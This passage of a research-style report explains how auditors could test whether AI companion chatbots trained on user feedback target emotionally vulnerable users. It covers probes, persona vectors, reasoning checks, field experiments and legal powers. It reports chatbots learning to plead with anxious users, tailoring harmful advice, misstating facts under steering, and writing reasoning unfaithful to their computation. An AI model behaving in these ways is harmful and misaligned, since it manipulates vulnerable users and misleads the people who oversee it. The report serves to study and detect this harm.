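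Those differences can be large, as in the experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, so the company should train several copies of each version. Meta's comparison of three weights on predicted hearts is the closest published example of this design, although it did not compare users by trait. Each round of Meta's training used 256 high-end processors for one to two days, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 processor-hours. At that rate, training three copies with the signal and three without would take about 37,000 to 74,000 processor-hours. If an app uses the reward model only to choose among drafts, the company can run the equivalent test by switching the reward model off.

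In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that their predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversation correlated highly with the scores of a reward model trained on annotators' judgements. A chatbot retrained without thumbs-ups could therefore still learn much the same behaviour from those judgements.

A new version can also learn a habit from old conversations. When the same team removed every emoji from the text that its reward model scored, the chatbot's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team concluded that the chatbot had imitated earlier turns in its training conversations. Logs from a clingy companion contain its pleas, so a version retrained on those logs could learn to plead even without the suspected reward. A fair test would use conversations and a starting model from before the company introduced the signal. If the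 targeting persists in a test that uses later conversations or a later model, feedback could still have caused it.

Williams and colleagues point out that only the developer can check the model on the conversations it trained on. An auditor with access to those conversations doesn't have to guess the right trait. The auditor could have both versions answer a large sample of logged messages, then fit a statistical model to find anything that predicts where only the later version pleads. This might reveal a cue as arbitrary as the favourite colour in Williams and colleagues' simulation, which no outside auditor would think to test.

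### Reading a model's estimate of its user

Comparing versions shows what changed in the replies but not what information about a user produced them. Researchers look for that information in a model's activations using a *probe*. This is a small classifier that learns to predict something, such as the user's age, from the activations x. A common kind computes

p = σ(θ · x),

where θ is a list of learned weights and p is the probability that the user belongs to a given group.

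Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built such probes for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They added the words "I think the age of this user is" to each conversation and trained "reading" probes on the activations at the end of that phrase. They trained a second set, the "control" probes, on the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the chatbot replies.

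They then tested whether the directions found by the probes affected the replies. For each attribute they chose 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They shifted the activations towards one kind of user and then towards the opposite kind, and asked GPT-4 to match each reply to its kind of user, which guessing would get right about half the time.

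| Attribute | Reading probe: accuracy | Reading probe: replies matched | Control probe: accuracy | Control probe: replies matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

For every attribute, the probe that identified the attribute more accurately was worse at changing the reply. A probe therefore shows only that activations contain information about a trait. After a model processes a message about fear of abandonment, its activations will contain traces of that message, whether or not they affect what it writes next. Researchers can test for influence by changing the activations and seeing whether the reply changes.

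The chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii. When the researchers shifted its activations towards its representation of a user of low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, concludes that the reading probes' high accuracies can neither establish nor rule out that the chatbot represents its user internally. Garg trained a simple classifier on short sequences in the text of the same conversations, with no access to the chatbot's activations. It reached 92 to 98% accuracy, and every reading probe's accuracy fell within the classifier's margin of error. The invented users had written so plainly in character that almost any method could identify them.

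Garg proposes reporting how much a probe adds to what the text already gives away:

(probe accuracy − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

The floor is the accuracy of the simple classifier, and the ceiling is the best accuracy the full input allows, here taken as 100%. If the probe and the simple classifier both score 96%, the result is zero. Researchers trained probes on comparisons of numbers to detect whether a statement is true, then tested them on Spanish–English translations. The simple classifier scored 49% and the probes reached 97%, which gives (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.94. An auditor could similarly train a probe for attachment anxiety on conversations about friends and test it on conversations about work, where the telltale words would differ.

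Probes are also less accurate with real people. Chen and colleagues displayed their chatbot's estimates on a dashboard while 19 volunteers asked it for advice. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were correct more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). One man noticed that the chatbot was suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed that it had classified him as a woman. The probe's reading was wrong about his gender but apparently matched the chatbot's own estimate, which matters more than the truth in an audit of targeting.

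Chen and colleagues did not test attachment anxiety, and a probe trained on invented anxious users might fail on real ones. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that probes trained on planted cues worked almost perfectly on similar examples but failed on what a model had inferred from natural conversations. Probes trained on those natural inferences did much better across both kinds of example.

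The directions that probes rely on may shift over a long relationship. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined this for concepts such as factuality. An auditor would therefore need to check a probe late in a conversation as well as in the opening messages where it was trained.

With a working probe, the auditor could shift the activations towards "anxious" in a secure persona's conversation and see whether pleas increase. The auditor could then shift them away from "anxious" in an anxious persona's conversation and see whether pleas decrease. The second test would be more informative, because a large shift can produce behaviour that never occurs in normal use, whereas pleas that disappear when the auditor suppresses the estimate probably depended on it. The auditor could also apply shifts of the same size in random directions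 to check whether any disturbance has the same effect.

### Persona vectors

A probe of this kind concerns the user, while a *persona vector* concerns the chatbot's own manner, such as how sycophantic it is. In a simple method, researchers average the activations from replies that show a trait and subtract the average from replies that don't. The result is a direction v, and the reading for a new reply with activations x is

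x · v/|v|,

which measures how far the activations lie in that direction. The steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used to make a chatbot warmer or colder is a close relative, though they used it to change behaviour and not to monitor it.

An auditor could build an activation vector for clinging and compare the model's readings with anxious and secure simulated users, before and after feedback training. A gap that appeared during training might reveal a change in manner too slight for judges to notice in the replies. The auditor could then alter the model's internal estimate of the user to test whether it affects the clinging reading.

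These readings can mislead because the directions for different traits overlap. The warmth vector in the UK trial also made the chatbot much more sycophantic. Suppose the directions for warmth and sycophancy have a cosine similarity of 0.5, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If training moves a companion's activations two units along the warmth direction alone, the sycophancy reading rises by one unit. Anyone using persona vectors therefore has to check the readings against the model's actual replies.

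### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and an auditor with internal access may be able to read reasoning that users never see. A note such as "she is afraid of being left, so I should ask her to stay" would be a valuable lead. But the model generates its reasoning the same way it generates its replies, so the reasoning is not a record of the computation that produced a reply. A model can also respond to a cue without mentioning it in its reasoning.

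Feedback training can distort a chatbot's written reasoning even when developers never train on that reasoning. The chatbots in the simulation by Williams and colleagues wrote no reasoning during training, yet when they did so afterwards, they sometimes misread the user's situation to justify harmful advice. Asking a chatbot to explain itself is no more reliable. When the researchers confronted one about tailoring its advice, it tended either to refuse to continue or to admit the tailoring. The admission was true, but a chatbot could produce a similar one just by agreeing with the accusation. These were small models from 2024, and models trained specifically to reason may rely more on their written reasoning.

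The auditor can test a suspicious passage by deleting or rewriting it and letting the model finish its reply. If the plea disappears, the passage probably contributed to it; otherwise, the cause may lie elsewhere.

### Access and false alarms

The tests need different kinds of access. A company could let an auditor submit conversations to its reward model without handing over the model itself. Probes require access to the model's activations, and retraining requires access to almost everything.

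| Test | Access needed | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Logs, user reactions and selection rules, linked to consenting users' questionnaires | Susceptible users supply more approvals only because they write more |
| Reward model | Permission to score chosen replies with the version used in training | The anxious persona asked for reassurance, so the clinging reply fits better |
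| Before and after feedback | Both versions, with the same app instructions and memory | Another change made at the same time caused the difference |
| Retraining without the signal | The starting model, data, training program and computing power | The runs differ by chance |
| Probes with interventions | The model's activations and the ability to change them | An unnaturally large shift produces pleas that normal use never would |
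| Persona vectors | The model's activations | General warmth registers as clinging or sycophancy |
| Written reasoning | The full text before any summary or filter | The model is writing the thoughts of a possessive character |

The company will usually have to do the retraining itself, so it could influence the result. The auditor can limit this by fixing the definition of a plea and the number of runs in advance, and by keeping the test personas secret until the company has delivered every version.

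## Evidence from real use and the legal power to obtain it

Tests of a companion's replies and internal workings can show that it treats anxious users differently, and that feedback training caused the difference. They can't show whether real users become attached as a result, or whether this happens mainly to people with particular traits. Research trials come closer to answering these questions, but their participants talk for a few weeks to a chatbot that somebody else chose. Actual users choose their own companion, may keep it for years, and can spend money on it or leave a human partner for it. To study them, researchers need either an experiment run by the company or access to its records.

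### An experiment inside a company

Companies already run experiments close to the kind needed. Chai assigned new users to different reward models, and Meta gave users versions of its assistant that put different weights on predicted hearts. But the companies measured messages, hearts and return visits, not attachment.

To study attachment, a company could randomly withhold two things from new users. One is training on user reactions. The other is personalisation, meaning the saved notes and profile that the companion receives about each person. Everyone would complete an attachment questionnaire before the first conversation, and the company would follow them for at least six months. Suppose that average separation distress at the end, on a scale from 0 to 100, looked like this:

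| Version of the companion | Users high in attachment anxiety | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feedback training nor personalisation | 30 | 20 |
| Personalisation only | 32 | 21 |
| Feedback training only | 36 | 21 |
| Both | 46 | 22 |

In these invented results, feedback training adds 6 points for anxious users without personalisation and 14 points with it. For other users it adds 1 point either way. Feedback training therefore affects anxious people more, and stored information about them increases the effect. But the companion might still send everyone the same pleas, with anxious people feeling them more strongly, so researchers would also have to compare the replies each group received.

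Separation distress is only one outcome to measure. The company's records would supply hours of use and spending, but researchers would have to ask participants about romantic feelings and about time spent with friends and partners. They should also keep surveying people who delete the app. Otherwise the results would leave out anyone who quit because the companion was harming them.

The experiment should use new users because taking a feature away from existing ones is itself a loss. Users grieved when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, and if a study began by removing a feature, researchers could mistake such grief for an effect of the version users were moved to.

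Outside researchers can study the effect of an entire product by asking people to stop using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference was still present two weeks after participants resumed using AI. The fourteen-day group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising, partly because they asked others for help they would normally have got from AI.

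Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of these participants, so the result provides little evidence about romance. It does show that a field experiment can detect changes in participants' relationships with other people within two weeks. But because participants gave up the whole assistant, the experiment can't separate the effects of the assistant's training or personalisation from those of having it available.

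### Harm that averages and ratings can hide

Suppose a new version raises separation distress by 20 points in the most susceptible 2% of users and lowers it by 0.4 points in everyone else. The average change is

0.02 × 20 − 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.008 points.

A company that looked only at the average would conclude that nothing had happened. To find the harm, it would have to compare groups defined by traits measured beforehand, or count how many users of each version end up with very high distress. The count would reveal a badly affected minority even if researchers had picked the wrong trait.

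Satisfaction ratings have a different weakness, because people can like what harms them. Business Standard describes a study of more than 157,000 Google Play reviews by researchers at the Indian Institute of Management in Lucknow. Many users who reported addictive behaviour or unhealthy attachment still rated the app highly. The reviews can't establish that the app caused either problem.

### Consent and stopping rules

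Companies often run A/B tests without asking each user, but an experiment that measures attachment anxiety and links it to private conversations needs explicit consent before any relationship begins. Participants should know that versions differ in emotional style and that they can withdraw without losing their companion. Knowing this may make them more guarded, so the experiment could underestimate the effect in ordinary use. Volunteers may also differ from other users, which the company could check by comparing volunteers' hours of use and spending with anonymous totals for people who declined.

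Some stopping rules should apply to individuals. If a participant reports suicidal thoughts or abruptly stops seeing friends, a clinician should contact them, and the company should offer them a version without the suspected tactic. An independent board should also be able to stop the whole experiment. It would need the results for each trait group as well as the overall results.

Checking accumulating data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. A board that checks five times, using the usual 5% threshold each time, has about a 14% chance of at least one. Stricter thresholds reduce this chance, but a board may reasonably accept more false alarms about harm than about benefit, because stopping a harmless experiment does comparatively little damage.

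Even stopping the interaction can hurt people who have become attached. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a finding that warning users before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their sense of loss, particularly among those more strongly attached. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no major companion platform has built a deliberate ending into its product, so a company running such an experiment would have to design one first.

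### What company logs have found

A company can search its logs for signs of attachment without running an experiment. Phang and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They used automated classifiers, which prompt a language model to check a conversation for a particular sign, such as loneliness or dependence. They analysed more than 3 million conversations without having people read them, and surveyed over 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were uncommon, and a small number of users had a disproportionate share of them.

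In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These signs included exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

The 1.2 million figure is weekly, and the published rate doesn't show whether the same people are counted each week. If they are, the yearly total would also be 1.2 million, which would suggest a persistent problem in a fairly small group. If different people showed these signs each week, the yearly total would be about 62 million, which would suggest brief episodes in a very large group.

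Classifier errors matter more when the behaviour is rare, as OpenAI warned. Suppose that only 0.10% of users were over-attached, and that the classifiers caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else. The reported rate would still be 0.15%, but nearly half of the flagged users would be false alarms. The true rate could just as well be higher than the reported one, if the classifiers missed more over-attached users than they wrongly flagged.

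Anthropic's study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers a broader kind of harm. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs or values, or leads them to act against those values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and rates were higher in personal areas such as relationships. The study also looked for conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. One of these, severe attachment to the chatbot, appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,200.

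A rate per conversation can't be read as a rate per person. If someone has 20 conversations a month and each carries an independent risk of 1 in 1,200, the chance of at least one such conversation that month is about 1.7%. These conversations probably cluster in the same people, so a smaller share of users would be affected, but each of them would have more of these conversations.

Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with greater disempowerment potential. For a system trained on approval, this is more worrying than the rates themselves, because it suggests that real feedback can favour replies that do not serve the user. But the researchers measured potential from transcripts. They did not measure what later happened to people or test whether susceptible users rated conversations differently from everyone else.

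Neither company's figures show that its chatbot caused the attachment, because the logs contain no comparison group that used a different version.

### Conversations that users donate

Independent researchers can ask users to share their chat histories and complete a questionnaire. They can then link what a person wrote to information the company may not have, but some participants drop out at each stage. *From Reliance to Overreliance* drew on a survey of 303 adults who used Replika or Character.AI. Of these, 167 agreed to donate their chats, and 37 of them supplied only screenshots. After the researchers removed transcripts that contained only role-played stories, they had 114 conversations from 110 people, just over a third of the people surveyed.

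Five annotators looked for 14 behaviours associated with emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or letting the AI make important judgements. At least one appeared in 63.2% of conversations, but only in 9.8% of users' messages. Observable harm to the user or their relationships appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

The 63.2% is more than 400 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 63.2% is the share of donated companion conversations that contained any of 14 behaviours at least once, while the 0.15% is the share of all ChatGPT users, most of whom use it for other things, who showed signs of heightened attachment in a given week. Anyone quoting a rate of emotional reliance therefore has to say who was counted, over what period, and how strong the signs had to be.

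The donated histories were also incomplete, and most were too short to show a bond developing. Users contributed a median of 47 turns, though a few very long histories raised the mean to 439. Among the 63 people whose files had usable timestamps, the median history covered about a tenth of a day. Excluding role-play made the remaining messages easier to interpret as sincere, but it may have removed romances that people conducted through fictional characters.

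What people say about their use can differ from what their chats contain. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, yet half described the bots with terms such as friend, companion or romantic partner, and more than 80% of the transcripts involved emotional and social support. Among users with small offline social networks, intense use was associated with lower wellbeing. The question requires this kind of comparison by user type, but this finding is only a correlation.

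Other collections contain only chats that users chose to share. Lerman (2025) analysed over 17,000 chats posted on Reddit and found that companions follow and mimic users' emotions and amplify positive ones. People probably post chats that are unusually touching, funny or disturbing, so the collection is better evidence of what companions can do than of what they usually do.

### People who struggle to leave

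A preprint study led by Carnegie Mellon University examined people who had trouble giving up an AI companion. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered*, the researchers analysed 2,782 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 such people. They use the term "addictive intimacy" for relationships in which the qualities that make a companion emotionally rewarding also make it difficult to leave.

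The same article describes a woman in her twenties who sometimes spent six to eight hours a day with characters on Character.AI and hid this from her boyfriend. Her use lasted more than a year and contributed to the end of their relationship. The company's logs would have recorded her hours of use but not the effect on her relationship.

The Carnegie Mellon sample can show what it is like to be unable to leave, but not how common this is, because the researchers selected people who had the problem. Forum posts overstate how common it is, even when researchers collect all of them. Suppose that 1% of users struggle to leave and are 20 times as likely as others to post about their companion. Roughly 17% of the posts would then come from them. Selection can also create a false link with a trait. If anxious people are more likely to post about their difficulties, anxiety will look like a cause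 of those difficulties in forum data even if it is not.

Collecting more posts does not remove this bias. *Frictionless Love* (2026) examined 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities for signs of behavioural addiction, including repeated failed attempts to quit. The sample is large enough to compare the roles that companions play in users' accounts, but all of those accounts come from people who joined a forum. In a smaller study of teenagers, Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* reports that researchers chose just over 300 posts because their writers had described dependency on Character.AI, so finding dependency in those posts was expected.

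Open surveys attract people who may have no chatbot companion. Lee and colleagues received 502 responses to a survey of people in close relationships with chatbots, and kept 43 after removing spam and implausible answers. They don't claim that the results generalise.

### What the US Federal Trade Commission can demand

Researchers depend on volunteers, but some authorities can compel companies to answer questions. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order detailed reports from companies even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that provide companion-like chatbots. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The makers of Replika and Chai are not on the list.

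The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, process what users write, generate replies, and test for harm before and after release. The answers could reveal whether the companies train their models on user reactions, although the orders do not mention this specifically. The FTC was particularly interested in children and teenagers, so the answers may compare age groups. But the companies have no reason to report how effects vary with users' attachment anxiety unless they have already measured this.

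By December 2026 the FTC did not appear to have published any findings. That is not unusual, since its report on similar orders to social media companies took almost four years. A separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers became public in September 2026. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation but gave no details, so it is unclear whether it covers emotional dependence.

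### California's SB 243

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must publish their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report on their suicide-response procedures and how often they referred users to crisis services.

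None of this covers training signals or how a companion's effects vary between users. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals and required independent audits, but legislators removed both provisions before passing it.

Lawsuits may be the more useful legal route to this evidence. Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that injured users can sue without waiting for a regulator. A court can then order a company to hand over relevant documents, potentially including test results and training records. But a settlement can end a case before that evidence becomes public. In January 2026, for instance, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot.

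Another Carnegie Mellon project already uses court documents from cases of alleged harm because private chat logs are so difficult to obtain (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). Lawsuits tend to concern the most serious outcomes, so these records are even less typical than forum posts.

### Inspection and data access in the EU

European data protection authorities have broader powers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they can audit a company, enter its premises and order it to provide any information they need for an investigation. Individuals can demand a copy of their own data, which makes it easier to donate that data to researchers. Italy's authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025 and opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model. Authorities can use these powers to investigate training on users'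 reactions when those reactions are personal data, but the powers do not oblige a company to measure attachment.

The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems, and the national authorities that enforce it can require documents and technical information about a suspect product. The Act explicitly gives them access to training data only for systems it classifies as high-risk, and a companion chatbot is not automatically in that category. Since August 2026, companies have also had to make clear to users that they are interacting with an AI, and the European Commission has been able to request information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

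The Digital Services Act lets approved independent researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, but only from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. This excludes most companion apps.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in December 2025 addressed induced attachment more directly than the American or European laws. It prohibited providers from making emotional dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and from obstructing users who wanted to leave. It also required them to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction, and get separate consent to train on users' conversations.

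Under the draft, large services had to submit a safety assessment to the regulator, covering hours of use, the age and distribution of users, and how the company identified people at high risk. The duties now in force may differ. The assessments would go to the authorities, not to the public or independent researchers.

A company required to estimate each user's dependence could use the estimate to protect the user, but a system would need the same information to target that user. An inspector should therefore check whether the company has an estimate and whether it is available to the companion or its reward model.

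| Power | What companies must disclose | Does it cover training signals? | Does it cover effects by type of user? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC orders | Answers to the FTC on engagement, revenue, testing and use of data | Possibly, through questions about how companies use conversations | Mainly children and teenagers | No findings apparently published |
| California's SB 243 | AI status to users; suicide procedures and referrals to the state | No | No, though minors get extra protection | In force; annual reports start in July 2027 |
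| GDPR | Personal data to users; information needed for an investigation to authorities | Yes, if an authority asks and the signals are personal data | Only if the company has measured them | In force |
| EU AI Act | AI status to users; technical information to authorities on request | Possibly, during an investigation | Only if the company has measured them | Prohibitions and AI disclosure in force |
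| China's rules (details from the draft) | Safety assessments to the regulator | Consent needed to train on conversations | Age, user groups and people at high risk | In force since July |

### Records that already exist

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how much evidence one company can hold and how easily outsiders could lose the chance to examine it. The company filed in October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, according to TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets*. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that it planned to sell the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with its risk scores for users it had flagged. Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026) adds that the proposed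 contract includes usage analytics, training datasets and the models themselves.

Together, these materials are most of what an internal audit would need. Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale, or at least to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. Their privacy concern is strong, since the proposed agreement did not require the buyer to honour users' deletion requests. But excluding or deleting the data could destroy evidence of how the companion affected people. A court could protect both interests by keeping a sealed copy for approved investigators. The auction was due on 1 December and the sale hearing on 7 and 8 December.

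None of the laws described here requires a company to run the field experiment, but an authority could demand the results of A/B tests that a company has already run, in which users were randomly assigned to versions. The analysis would also need a measure of users' traits from before they met the companion, which Replika's sign-up questions about mental health might supply. If the company has kept the answers and the records of its past tests, an authority could require it to compare how the versions affected spending, hours of use and return visits among people who did and did not report a problem. The answers would be a crude substitute for an attachment questionnaire, and the logs would not measure love. Still, if a version increased use mainly among people who had reported problems, that would be direct evidence that a deployed companion affects vulnerable users differently.
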